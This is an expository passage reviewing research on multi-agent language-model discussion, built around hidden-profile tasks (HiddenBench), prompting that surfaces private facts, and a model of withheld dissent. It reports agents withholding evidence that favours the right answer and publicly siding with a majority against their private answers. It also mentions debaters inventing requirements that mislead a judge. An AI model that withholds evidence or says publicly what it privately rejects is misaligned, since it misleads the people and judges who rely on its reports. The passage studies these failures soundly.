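Truth-seeking debaters are instructed to add any missing evidence. A strict test of whether they do this is to give each debater a fact that nobody else has. The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of test, called a *hidden profile*, in 1985. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member knows privately. *Consilience* (2026) describes how AI researchers adapted the test for language models.

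Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose an evacuation site. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They know that North Hill has a driveway but offers only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also has one private fact:

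- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked, which leaves North Hill. No agent knows which of its facts the others lack.

Li and colleagues built 65 tasks of this kind, called HiddenBench, and tested 15 models. After discussion, agents were right 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. To find out why, the researchers had every agent in 18 of the tasks reveal everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that the agents could combine the facts but hadn't brought them up.

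People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups revealed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate, and 2.3 when a language model facilitated the discussion.

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, searched the messages of three models on HiddenBench and found that agents stated private facts in full at most 2.4% of the time. The search matched strings, so it would have missed paraphrases. The prompt also told agents to write only one or two sentences, which left them little room to share. Still, the transcripts clearly lacked useful evidence. A model that read the whole discussion before deciding was right 22% to 34% of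 the time, compared with 34% to 37% for one that saw no notes.

### Which instructions bring facts out

On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from about 23% to 47%. Li and colleagues then tried a more specific procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

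This procedure is close to ColMAD's instructions to its debaters. The result is good evidence that detailed truth-seeking instructions can change what models tell each other, though the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, where the shared facts aren't chosen to mislead. ColMAD's debaters also all read the same task, so the closest equivalent to a private fact is a line that the other debater overlooked.

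The effect depends on the model, too. When Imel and colleagues told agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation, a decider that read the discussion became 31 points more accurate with Llama but showed no detectable change with Qwen. Telling agents to disagree had even less predictable effects. In Li and colleagues' tests, one dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

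### Public agreement and private dissent

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each agent in every round for a public statement and, in a separate query, for an answer they promised nobody would see. Agents told to value cohesion sided publicly with the majority more often than agents told to be honest, and groups that withheld more dissent gained less from discussion.

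Their mathematical model shows when a small minority with the right answer can win over a group. Let *c* be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the chance that it then adopts that answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer. Each round multiplies the size of the minority by about

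1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

so the minority grows only if

*c* < γ / (γ + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 55%. The minority grows by 16% per round when dissenters give way 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% per round when they give way 70% of the time.

The measured rates are harder to interpret than the formula. Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding dissent if its previous private answer differed from the majority's but its next public answer matches the majority's, so the count includes agents persuaded by a good argument. They also accept that a private answer does not prove what a model believes.

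Each message could contain at most one private clue, so the agents had to choose what to leave out. Models that reason at length before answering tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence for the right one. GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence but made worse use of it. ColMAD's instruction to test both sides is meant to counter this kind of selective sharing.

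### Testing whether a behaviour matters

A transcript may show that a debater invented a requirement and that the judge then gave the wrong answer, but it can't show that the invention caused the mistake. The judge might have been wrong anyway, and a hard question can lead to both bad arguments and bad verdicts. To find the cause, researchers have to change the debater's behaviour while keeping everything else the same.

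Mansuri and colleagues fixed how often agents withheld dissent, using four models. When agents always withheld it, discussion brought almost no gain. When they never did, the gain increased only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had often differed. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so withheld dissent was not limiting their gains.

To test the influence of repetition, Imel and colleagues gave a model notes from a discussion in which each fact was labelled with the agents who had stated it. When the widely shared facts were misleading, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, although the facts and their order stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved from 72.8% to 97.2%. When the widely shared facts were useful, removing the labels lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 11 points. The experimenters had given the shared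 facts to every agent, so the number of agents who repeated a fact did not indicate its importance. A debate judge may also mistake repetition for importance when two debaters make the same point.

Chen and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on the faults they coded. They could have removed the invented claims from competitive transcripts and asked the same judge to decide again. A rise in its accuracy would have shown that those claims were misleading it.
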